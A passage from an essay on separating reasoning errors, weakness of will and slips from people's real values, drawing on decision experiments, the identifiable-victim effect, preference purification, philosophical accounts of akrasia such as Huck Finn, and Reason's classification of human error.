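Across all 468 violations, students changed their choices in 47%, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. In the rest, they changed something else or were still inconsistent afterwards. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpreted the changed choices as mistakes by the students' own standards. They suspected that tiredness was why students left many of the conflicts alone, since this happened more often towards the end, though that difference could have been due to chance.

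### Which rules people stand by

Revision rates for individual rules varied widely around the average. Students changed their choices to fit independence, the rule that Savage broke and then obeyed, in only about a third of violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence again online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit it in 31% of violations, but those who had accepted the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that rule at the same rate. So some of the revisions were probably due to compliance or confusion.

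The online participants also took a test of whether they think past a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If breaking independence were a plain reasoning error, we would expect careful reasoners to be the most likely to correct it.

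Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time to test whether people were more willing to revise their choices to fit a sensible rule than to fit its opposite. This was clearly true only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For consistency, the test was too weak to settle the question because only 5% of students had accepted the opposite rule. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The difference appeared again but was smaller. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite.

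People rarely correct violations of independence, perhaps because they understood the rule and rejected it, or because they never saw how their choices broke it. Bayle and colleagues find support for both explanations, but the choices reflect preferences only if the first is right. They point out that independence and dominance, whose violations people seldom corrected, involve mixing lotteries and are harder to follow than transitivity.

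If difficulty is the problem, breaking independence into easier steps should help. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, split the reasoning behind independence into six principles, each simple enough to be obvious. They had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. When two of a student's choices conflicted with one of the principles, they showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. They also asked about pairs that agreed, so that the question itself would not signal an error. Students revised 46% of the conflicting pairs and only 1.9% of the others.

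Among the 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%. Violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. But adherence did not improve for one of the six principles, which required people to choose the same way whether or not they could see what might have happened earlier but didn't. Benjamin and colleagues connect this exception to regret, which is what Allais's defenders would have predicted. The choices were hypothetical, so regret had no real consequences, but the experiment suggests that people violate independence partly because it is complicated and partly because they care about what might have been.

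An older experiment, reported in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), had already cast doubt on Savage's view. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people Allais's problem and then an argument against whatever they had chosen. Those who had violated independence read Savage's reasoning, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's. When they chose again, violations were still common. The sample was tiny and no money was at stake, but Bayle and colleagues note that two much larger recent studies found the same result.

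One of these studies paid 147 participants according to their choices. Before reading any argument, 60 of them broke the rule. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of those 60 to obey it, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading the case for Allais, so 61 people were breaking it by the end. This is a problem for Gilboa's criterion, because people's second thoughts depend on which argument they read, and an experimenter who showed everyone only Savage's would have counted many choices as mistakes.

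Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had biased their experiment in favour of the rules in a similar way. Absurd opposites may have made the ordinary rules look better, and the display of the lotteries didn't show why anyone might want to break them. So Herweg, Hippel and colleagues removed the opposites and arranged the lotteries so that participants could see what they might regret. In one question, the first lottery paid €30 with probability 20%, €9 with probability 42% and otherwise nothing. The second had the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so dominance favours the first. But both depended on the same random number from 1 to 100, and participants could see that for 20 of those numbers the first would pay nothing and the second €30.

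In this version, the share of participants who accepted a rule ranged from about 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Dominance was the exception, with roughly as many mistakes as intentional violations.

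We shouldn't take either the 70% or Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47% as a general estimate. The 70% comes from lotteries that Herweg and colleagues deliberately chose to give people a reason to break the rules. But the experiments suggest that people treat some inconsistencies as reasoning errors, especially when they can see them easily and have no reason to defend them. When people can justify a choice by something they care about, such as avoiding regret, many keep it.

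### One child and millions

Similar patterns appear in moral choices about saving lives. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people about a programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People thought more highly of it when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. Other researchers asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

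This may be a reasoning error, if people value each life equally but can't feel the difference between a large number and a much larger one. But they may instead care about solving most of a problem, or have a fixed sum in mind for good causes, in which case their answers follow from what they want. Most of us would think worse of someone who cared more about the proportion than about the people, but that would be a criticism of the person's values.

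The identifiable-victim effect, in which people give more to one named person than to a large number of anonymous ones, allows a more direct test. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in questionnaires, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing hunger, gave $2.83 on average. Those who read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans gave an average of $1.17.

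Before the request, half of each group had read a short explanation of the effect. It contrasted a baby who fell down a well in Texas in 1987 and received more than $700,000 in donations with the thousands of children who die in car accidents and attract far less sympathy. People who had read this gave Rokia only $1.36. They gave the anonymous victims $1.26, hardly more than people who had not read it. Learning about the inconsistency almost removed it by making people less generous to Rokia.

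By Gilboa's criterion this looks like an error, since people behaved differently once they knew about it. But the explanation only gave them a reason to treat the two causes alike. They could have done that by giving $2.83 to both, since consistency is no reason to prefer the lower figure. Anyone who calls the effect an error still has to say whether the mistake was too much sympathy for Rokia or too little for the others, and that depends on what the donors value. If a government adviser, human or AI, pointed out the same inconsistency to a minister, the minister might cut the aid budget and feel that the decision was more rational.

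The donors may not have changed their minds at all. Each saw only one request, so nobody noticed an inconsistency in their own giving and corrected it. In another of the paper's experiments, people gave Rokia less after doing unrelated calculations than after answering questions about their feelings. The explanation may have worked in the same way, by making people less emotional.

In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov ran a fairer test, which let people compare the causes directly. People who considered only one identified child gave more than people who considered only a group of children, but people who had to choose between the two preferred to help the group. This reversal is better evidence that favouring one child is a mistake by the donors' own standards, at least when they could help more children for the same money.

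The original finding may also be less reliable than it looked. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated parts of the 2007 study in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), with about a thousand people and hypothetical donations. They found no identifiable-victim effect, so the explanation had no effect to reduce. Real donations might have given a different result, but we should not put much weight on the exact sums people gave to Rokia.

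### Whether there is anything underneath the errors

Economists who advise governments often want to know what people would choose if they made no errors. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to work this out preference purification. Infante and colleagues describe a method for advising doctors whose patients are unconscious. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. An analyst estimates how strongly the patient's aversion to losses and distorted sense of probability affected the answers, removes both effects, and advises the doctor to act on the preferences that remain. The analyst therefore treats the aversion to losses as an error without having asked the patient, although it may have been a real preference.

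Infante and colleagues have a deeper objection. Purification works only if a consistent set of preferences lies beneath a person's errors, and they see no reason to assume that one does. They think economists have pictured a human being as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a shell of faulty psychology, so that correcting for the shell reveals what the agent wants. But nobody has explained what mental process would give this inner agent consistent preferences.

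They illustrate the point with a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited knowledge, intelligence, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But unless something settles how much pleasure is worth how much health, he may find that neither option is better. He still feels drawn to whichever food is at the front, so his choice could depend on its position without any mistake in his reasoning.

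If we required a rational person to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could comply by deciding arbitrarily that he prefers fruit. We would learn nothing about Joe from that decision, because Joe has never made it.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are errors. Someone who wants cheap electricity and picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same supply has made a mistake, because the prices determine which tariff is better. Their objection applies when no comparable fact determines which option is better, as in many of the strange situations that worried Dai. If a player has no settled view about whether to shut down a game full of sentient creatures, removing every error from the player's reasoning may not produce one.

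Hausman replied in 2016 that purification does not need an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets every binge. We can say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without any theory of how her mind works. Hausman describes a purified preference as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to her (quoted by Benjamin and colleagues). He also thought Allais's problem was a misleading example to dwell on, because some respectable theories of rational choice permit the original preferences.

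This is a good answer for the woman, because her concern for her health and her regret both count in favour of the fruit. It helps less with Joe, who has no such regret. Hausman does not think sound reasoning must always produce a ranking, so he and his critics may disagree mainly about how many real choices are like hers.

A later defence of purification makes Hausman's idea more exact by drawing on the philosopher John Broome's work on rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes. For example, a person is incoherent if she intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit and that the choice is up to her, but doesn't intend to choose the fruit. Her purified preferences are the ones she would have if she were fully coherent but otherwise as much like her actual self as possible. This definition doesn't require a hidden agent to exist, because it depends on how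 her attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them.

Several coherent versions of a person may be equally close to the real one. Savage could have become consistent by switching to Gamble 3, as he did, or by keeping Gamble 4 and switching to Gamble 2, and either way he would have changed one choice. Someone who gives the two valuations of the mug could raise the lower or reduce the higher, and Rokia's donors faced the same problem. Such ties would be more damaging if the defence used purified preferences to define a person's good, but it treats them only as fallible evidence of it. A tie still leaves an adviser without an answer, and Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result suggests that anyone who has only a person's behaviour to go on is in a worse position.

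### Tests that don't ask for second thoughts

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to look for errors, other than asking people to reconsider, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. It calls a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information as the person, knew exactly what the person wanted and could calculate perfectly would have chosen differently.

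They applied the methods to a close relative of Allais's problem. A participant might choose between $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30, and later between a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30. Both probabilities in the later question are one-fifth of those in the first, so expected utility theory requires the same choice in both. But people chose the safer option 15 percentage points more often when it was certain.

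The most direct method was to ask participants to fill in the probabilities and prizes for the options, to check that they understood them. They made mistakes in 11% of cases. The inconsistency was 15 points among choices where they had answered correctly and 8 points where they had not, so it doesn't seem to come from misreading the question. But the check can miss other errors. In similar questions that involved no risk, where one payment was larger than the other, many people filled in everything correctly and still chose the smaller payment.

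Researchers also asked people how confident they were in their choices, on the theory that people often sense when they have chosen badly. Strangely, by this measure, the people who did not show the usual pattern were more likely to be in error. When the researchers asked participants why they lacked confidence, many said that they might be unlucky or that they liked both options about equally, neither of which is a mistake.

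The remaining method tested whether people made the same choices in questions without risk, where those choices would plainly be wrong. They did, which seemed to show that the risky choices were errors too. But some participants had mistaken the riskless questions for risky ones, and the pattern was much weaker among people who understood them. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither confidence nor matching patterns can yet reliably find the errors that comprehension checks miss.

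They also separate three ways a decision can go wrong. A person may misunderstand the options or their consequences, fail to find the best option, or judge the consequences by the wrong standard. They doubt that anyone could prove the third. For example, a critic might claim that people have too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to their health. The critic might show that they never thought about their health, or that they underestimate the risk of diabetes, but both are misunderstandings of the consequences. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the critic has no further fact to offer. The same would be true of the official if she had known about the forty deaths and not minded.

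## Weakness of will

A person may also decide that sugary drinks are not worth the damage, resolve to stop, and open another can that evening. They knew the facts and drew the right conclusion by their own standards, but acted against it. Philosophers have long argued about how this is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Plato's Socrates denied that it ever happens, because he thought nobody who believes a better course is open to them will carry on with a worse one.

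### Two accounts of a weak will

In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), the philosopher Donald Davidson gave the definition that most later writers start from. A person acts with a weak will if they intentionally do one thing while believing that they could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. This is puzzling because people seem to want most what they judge best, and to do what they want most. If both were always true, nobody could act this way.

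Davidson's solution was to distinguish judging something better "all things considered" from judging it better outright. A smoker may judge that her reasons, taken together, favour refusing a cigarette, but still conclude outright that smoking it is better. Davidson considers her irrational because her conclusion conflicts with her own assessment of the reasons. Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers reject part of this view because they doubt that weak-willed people reach the outright conclusion.

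Davidson argued that weakness of will can come from something like a sense of duty as well as from giving in to pleasure. He imagined lying comfortably in bed and remembering that he had not brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better to stay in bed, because missing one brushing will do no harm and getting up will spoil his sleep. But the feeling that he ought to brush them is too strong, and he gets up against his better judgement.

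The philosopher Richard Holton thinks Davidson's definition picks out the wrong people. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* he describes a man who accepts every argument for giving up meat but goes on eating it. If the man has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time, we would call him weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent and never intended to stop, we would find him odd, and perhaps blame him, but not call him weak-willed.

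Holton argues that weak-willed people give up their resolutions too readily. A resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to withstand desires they expect to have later, and weakness of will is unreasonably revising it because of those desires. Revising a resolution can also be reasonable. Holton imagines resolving to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If he becomes terribly thirsty after one day, he should drink, and refusing to would be stubbornness.

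The two accounts can differ on whether the official who approved the cheaper water treatment was weak-willed. She signed while thinking it wrong, so she was weak-willed by Davidson's definition, but she was weak-willed by Holton's only if she had already resolved to refuse. If the minister's call had instead frightened her into thinking that approval was best, she would not have acted against her judgement, but she might still have abandoned a resolution too easily.

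Someone can also break a resolution without having judged any option to be best. According to the review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton thinks people often choose between options they cannot compare or have no time to compare. Joe had no settled view about whether cake was better than fruit, but he could still resolve to eat fruit this month and then give in and choose cake.

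Holton first presented his account as what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will, but he later became less sure of this (Stroud and Svirsky 2025, *Notes to Weakness of Will*). Experiments suggest that people use the phrase for both kinds of failure, and that their answers also depend on whether they think the act was good or bad. So an investigator who wants to keep will and values apart can't simply ask bystanders whether someone was weak.

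Philosophers also disagree about whether will is a separate component. On a view like Hume's, people always act on their strongest desire, so a smoker who resists a cigarette must have wanted something else more, such as to be a person who keeps resolutions. Holton objects that resisting takes effort and doesn't feel like one desire outweighing another. People who hold back their emotions or control their attention also show raised blood pressure and a faster pulse. He concludes that willpower is a distinct faculty. The evidence of effort doesn't fully support that conclusion, since he admits that choosing between attractive dishes on a menu can be a struggle too. But the correction test requires only a difference between what people plan and what they do under temptation, which both sides accept.

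### Why a reversal suggests a failure of will

The simplest formal model of temptation describes how people value delayed rewards. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a version in which a person multiplies the value of a reward by 1/(1+d), where d is the number of days until the reward arrives. This is called hyperbolic discounting because the graph of 1/(1+d) is a hyperbola.

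Suppose a man who discounts in this way can have $100 on one day or $110 the day after. His valuations change as the day approaches:

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110, a day later | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | $110 |
| 9 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 | neither |
| 0 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |

A month ahead, one extra day hardly matters to him, so he plans to wait for the larger sum. On the day itself, waiting until tomorrow halves a reward's value to him, so he takes the $100. Most people probably discount much less steeply than this, but any curve of this shape can produce a reversal for some pair of rewards.

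Impatience alone doesn't cause the reversal. A woman who valued every reward 10% less for each day of delay would be very impatient, but she would compare $100 with 0.9 × $110, or $99, and prefer the $100 however far away the choice was. Because she never goes back on her own plans, her impatience could simply be what she prefers, though we might think it foolish.

The man's case is different because he learned nothing during the month. The sums and the one-day gap between them stayed the same. If he had discovered that he needed money for rent that evening, changing his mind would have been sensible. As it was, only the nearness of the money can explain the change, and he didn't regard nearness as a good reason when he made the plan.

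This fits Holton's account better than Davidson's. When the day comes, the man may sincerely judge that taking $100 is best, in which case he is not acting against his judgement. But if he had resolved to wait, he has given up the resolution because of the desire it was meant to help him resist.

His willingness to bind himself is further evidence. Someone who expected to choose well would have no reason to pay for fewer options, since they could ignore the bad ones. If the man pays a friend to hold the $100 out of his reach, he must expect that he would otherwise choose it, and think now that this would be a mistake. An investigator can then call his later choice an error based only on the man's own view.

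But many people with weak wills won't pay, because they wrongly expect to keep to their plans. Evans and colleagues call these people naive, and call those who predict their own lapses sophisticated. Only sophisticated people have a reason to bind themselves. The difference between the two may show even in the route someone takes to a restaurant.

People may also have reasons other than weakness of will to pay for commitment. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Hardly anyone can have been tempted both to go too little and to go too much, so some people must have been confused or trying to please the researchers.

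The reversal may sometimes be a reasoning error. Enke, Graeber and Oprea found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern when people valued payments that involved similar calculations but no delay. The pattern was stronger in people who were unsure of their answers. Someone who finds it hard to work out what $110 in 31 days is worth may give inconsistent answers without being tempted. Choices about money on a questionnaire are therefore weaker evidence of a failing will than someone repeatedly breaking a plan they understood.

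### How much behaviour comes from error

Economists have tried to estimate how much less people would consume if they were well informed and had perfect self-control. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, surveyed 18,000 American households whose grocery purchases were already on record. The survey tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked whether they had sugary drinks "more often than I should". People who answered "definitely" bought more than twice as many sugary drinks as people who answered "not at all".

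That difference could exist because some people like sugary drinks more. So the researchers also asked people how much they enjoyed various drinks and how important staying healthy was to them. They then compared households with similar tastes, incomes, education and other characteristics, and estimated how purchases varied with knowledge and self-control. Finally, they predicted what every household would buy if it knew as much as the dietitians and nutritionists in the survey, and if its members thought they never drank more than they should.

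The average household would buy 31% less, or 37% less when the calculation used what people said they drank instead of what they bought. Both figures combine the effects of ignorance and weak will, so they estimate error in general. Allcott and his colleagues do not count the remaining consumption, about two-thirds of the total, as a mistake merely because it is unhealthy.

The prediction assumes that, among households that look alike in the survey, any tastes the survey missed are unrelated to knowledge and self-control. The researchers call this assumption the "key weakness" of their approach. It would be false if, for example, people who especially love cola tended to drink more of it and feel guilty about it. The calculation would then treat some of their love of cola as an error. But the survey may also have missed some errors, such as not thinking about health at all while shopping,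 in which case the true share would be higher.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving people more self-control and watching what they do. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and put an app on their phones that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily limits. The app blocked them when they reached a limit, and they could usually change it only from the following day.

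Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Confused people might accept a strange contract once, as some of the gym-goers seem to have done, but these participants kept choosing limits after experiencing being locked out of Instagram.

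This is close to a correction test for weakness of will, because the limits only made it harder for people to abandon their own plans. They included no claim that social media was bad for people and no argument for using it less.

Economists usually quote a larger estimate from this experiment, that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. Another group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than other people. Using social media now evidently makes people want to use it more later, so a small failure of self-control can grow into a habit. The researchers built this effect into a mathematical model to get the 31%, which, unlike the measured 16%, depends on the model's assumptions about how habits build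 up.

In *Digital addiction*, a summary of the work, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that the effect varied widely around the average. They estimate that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers who had answered online advertisements in 2020, and the surveys guided them through choosing limits, so simply offering the feature to everyone would probably do less. Short videos have also become much more common since then, and they may be harder to resist.

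Newer research on gambling suggests that false beliefs can look like a weak will. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, studied frequent bettors in the United States, who expected on average to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they bet. The researchers measured self-control by how much participants valued a payment for betting less in future. They estimated the effect of self-control problems at 0.7 cents per dollar, compared with 7.8 cents for overoptimism. A fifth of the 444 participants said that they bet too much, according to Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026).

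Those of these bettors who lost money every week seem to have kept betting more often because they thought they were about to win than because they couldn't stop themselves. Showing bettors their past losses didn't help, because on average they remembered them accurately and expected to do better in future. Many of those who did see that they had a problem still refused to set limits, apparently because they weren't sure how much they would want to bet later. So refusing to set limits doesn't prove that someone has a strong will.

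Errors may account for even more of lottery spending. In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025) predicted that Americans would spend 43% less if they were unbiased. But the biases they measured included poor numeracy and statistical reasoning, so, as with soft drinks, we can't treat the figure as the share due to weak will.

We can learn little about more serious wrongdoing from these percentages. Researchers can study phone use and soft drink consumption this way because many people want to cut down on them. A tyrant who enjoys frightening his ministers may have no wish to stop, in which case a stronger will would not make him kinder.

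### Whether the impulsive self has a claim

All these estimates assume that a person's plans show what they really want and that their impulses do not. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott and colleagues say policy should help people act on their "long-run preferences". But the person who wants another half-hour of videos is the same person who set the time limit, and it isn't obvious why the earlier preference should count for more.

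People acting on impulse may even know something they didn't know when they made their plans. It is easy to decide at noon to work all evening, because nobody is laughing in the next room yet, and so a person may undervalue the pleasure of joining in. Someone who always kept to such plans might be very productive but have few friends.

In *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) report disagreement about whether governments should respect people's short-run or long-run preferences. They also explain that researchers must decide which choices to treat as unbiased before they can measure bias in the others. Their longer paper on soft drinks allows for a policy that gives some weight to the "in-the-moment self", under which less of what people drink would count as a mistake.

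One reply is that the impulsive self usually wants an exception to the plan rather than a different plan. On the day the man takes $100, he would still prefer to wait for $110 if offered the same choice for next month. A smoker who wants this cigarette may still want to have quit by the summer. So even when tempted, both agree with the planner about every occasion except the present one.

The reply works best when the person making the plan has experienced what they are giving up. The phone users had, since they could find out how annoying it was to be blocked and then raise their limits for the next day. They also planned to cut down on social media, not quit, and most of their use continued, which suggests that they had allowed for the pleasure it gave them. The reply is harder to apply to someone who resolves at 20 never to marry and falls in love at 30. Holton would ask whether it was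 reasonable to revise the resolution, but to answer that we may need to know what is good for the person, which is again a question about values.

### When weakness prevents something worse

So far, the plan has usually been better than the impulse. "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, discusses a case in which the plan is much worse. Huck, the young hero of Mark Twain's novel, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they get closer to the free states, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. He has grown up believing that a slave is property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him.

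Huck decides to turn Jim in and sets off for the shore in a canoe. Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim has ever had. Huck meets two men looking for runaway slaves, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he is ashamed and blames his failure on not having "the spunk of a rabbit".

Huck is weak-willed on both accounts. He acts against his own judgement of what he ought to do, and he abandons a resolution because of the sort of feeling he had to overcome to keep it. If he had been better at doing what he thought right, he would have returned Jim to slavery. Bennett emphasised that Huck never finds an argument against slavery. Every principle he knows requires him to hand Jim over, and he has only his sympathy for Jim on the other side.

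Bennett contrasted him with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In a speech to SS generals in October 1943, Himmler spoke openly about the extermination of the Jews. He said that most of his listeners knew what it was like to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and that they had endured this and remained decent, "apart from exceptions caused by human weakness". He also complained that every German seemed to know one decent Jew who ought to be spared.

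As Bennett read the speech, Himmler was praising his men for feeling pity and killing people anyway. If an SS man had let a family escape because he couldn't bear to shoot them, Himmler would have called him weak. By Davidson's definition Himmler might have been right, even though the man's weakness would have saved the family.

Bennett thought that principles are useful, and that we should not always follow our sympathies, because sympathies sometimes fail us, for instance when we are tired or angry, or when the people who need help are far away. But he thought we should also check our principles against our sympathies, and be suspicious of any principle that requires us to keep suppressing pity. He considered the morality of Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, worse than Himmler's. Edwards approved of God tormenting sinners for ever and, as far as Bennett could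 tell, felt no pity for them that might have made him reconsider.

### Whether Huck was really at fault

On Bennett's reading, Huck's good feelings happened to be stronger than his bad principles. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues instead, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), that during their time on the raft Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, who has hopes, fears and a family he misses. These are good reasons not to betray Jim, and Huck acts on them, although he could not state them as reasons and thinks he is doing wrong. Arpaly therefore holds that Huck deserves praise and that he did not do the right thing just by luck.

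Arpaly argued in 2000 that people can be more rational when they act against their better judgement than when they follow it. One of her examples is Emily, who has always believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. She becomes restless and unhappy on the course and eventually leaves, while still thinking that she ought to stay. She has plenty of evidence that the career doesn't suit her, and her feelings have responded to it, but she hasn't revised her opinion of what she should do.

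It is hard to tell from a single act whether someone is responding to good reasons or is merely soft-hearted. Earlier in the novel, Huck worries about some murderers stranded on a sinking steamboat and tries to send help, so perhaps he finds it hard to let anyone suffer, whatever they have done. This doesn't refute Arpaly, because a murderer's suffering is also a reason to help him. But it leaves open how much Huck's behaviour depends on what he has learned about Jim in particular. To find out, we would need to know whether he would have protected a runaway he had only just met.

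Others think something is still wrong with a person who ignores their own conclusions, even if they end up doing what they have most reason to do. Stroud and Svirsky record that Alison McIntyre, who had earlier defended such actions, came to think she had neglected this side of rationality. Huck can't rely on his feelings being right next time, and he can't explain to himself why he should trust them. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, raises the possibility that someone may be strong-willed in acting against their best judgement. Huck comes close to this later in the novel, when he writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, then tears it up and decides to help Jim even if he goes to hell for it.

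These cases complicate the correction test, because the order in which an investigator makes the repairs can affect where the blame seems to lie. If we strengthened Huck's will on the way to the shore and changed nothing else, he would hand Jim over, and we might conclude that he had bad values. If we first corrected his ideas about property, he would protect Jim without conflict, and a stronger will would only make him more dependable. We would then be more likely to say that his values had been good all along, because he cared about Jim and was mistaken about what that required.

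It also matters which failures of will an AI assistant helps people overcome. An SS man who was ashamed of his pity might have asked for the same help as the official who wanted to stand up to the minister, and an assistant that gave it would have made him a more reliable killer.

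## Slips, lapses and inconsistent judgement

The official had her facts right, reasoned soundly and stood up to the minister, but then put her written refusal in the wrong tray. Psychologists who study accidents have spent decades classifying failures like hers, mostly in hospitals, cockpits and power stations, where it is usually clear what the person was trying to do.

### Reason's classification

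The British psychologist James Reason set out an influential classification of errors in *Human Error* (1990) that starts from what the person intended. In a later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he explains it as a series of questions. If someone meant to act, did the action go as planned? If not, the error was either a slip, which is an action that comes out wrong, or a lapse, which is a failure of memory. If the action went as planned but didn't achieve what the person wanted, Reason calls the error a mistake, because the plan was inadequate.

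For example, a doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams of a drug and writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who prescribes the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need less, has made a mistake. If a pharmacist read the two prescriptions back, the first doctor would correct hers at once, but the junior doctor would confirm his. This partly explains Reason's observation, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and that people may go on debating whether something was a mistake at all.

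Slips and lapses are execution failures. Mistakes include both false beliefs and faulty reasoning, including the cognitive biases that psychologists study.

Slips happen most often to skilled people in familiar places, because they can act without paying much attention. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker into a low railway bridge, which tore off the top deck and killed six people. He normally drove that route in a single-decker, and he told the inquest that it "was not in my mind" that he was driving the taller bus. James Reason estimates that in about 40% of absent-minded slips, as in this one, a habit takes over from what the person meant to do.

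James Reason warns against assuming that a terrible result must have a terrible cause. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassed, but an operator's slip at Chernobyl in 1986 helped to destroy a nuclear reactor.

### Why people break rules

Reason put deliberate departures from a rule in a separate category, violations. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, he describes most violations as "deliberate but non-malevolent", so a person who knowingly breaks a rule does not necessarily have bad values. The Chernobyl operators, for example, shut down one safety system after another because they wanted to finish testing a device that was supposed to make the plant safer.

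Railway shunters, who coupled wagons together, had a more ordinary reason for breaking a safety rule. British Rail forbade them to stand between wagons that an engine was pushing together. But sometimes the coupling was too short to reach unless the buffers were squeezed, which happened only as the wagons met, so the only immediate way to join those wagons was to stand between them. In British Rail's last years, buffers trapped and killed shunters every year. Longer couplings would have removed the reason for breaking the rule without changing the shunters' values.

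Dutch and British researchers tested two explanations of rule-breaking on 182 workers on a North Sea oil platform. The first, that people are lazy and break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for 20% of the variation in how much the workers broke rules. The second predicted rule-breaking from how skilled workers thought they were, how well the work was planned, whether they saw a better way to do it and how likely they thought they were to break the rules. It accounted for 64%, and adding supervision and punishment raised this only to 67%. The comparison slightly favours the second explanation, because its last factor is close to what the researchers were trying to predict.

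False beliefs also contribute. Reason found that drivers who habitually break the rules overestimate their control over risky situations and underestimate the chance of harm. A ship's officer may pass too close to another vessel because he is bored and wants to show off. If he sincerely believes he is too skilful to hit it, his error is one of belief, though he may hold that belief because it suits him. If he knows the danger and thinks his amusement is worth the risk, the fault is in his values.

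Violations seem to reveal more about people's attitudes than errors do. According to *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants*, violations are more closely associated with attitudes and other social factors, while errors are more closely associated with weaknesses in abilities such as processing information. A violation is therefore a good reason to ask what someone cares about, but it isn't enough to answer that question.

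Knowing whether someone followed the rules isn't enough to judge their decision either. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the crew were supposed to follow the emergency procedure and gather in the accommodation area, which was in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died. Some divers ignored the procedure, climbed down to the sea and survived. *Bending the rules* (2016) points out that people call such behaviour a violation when it goes wrong and initiative when it succeeds.

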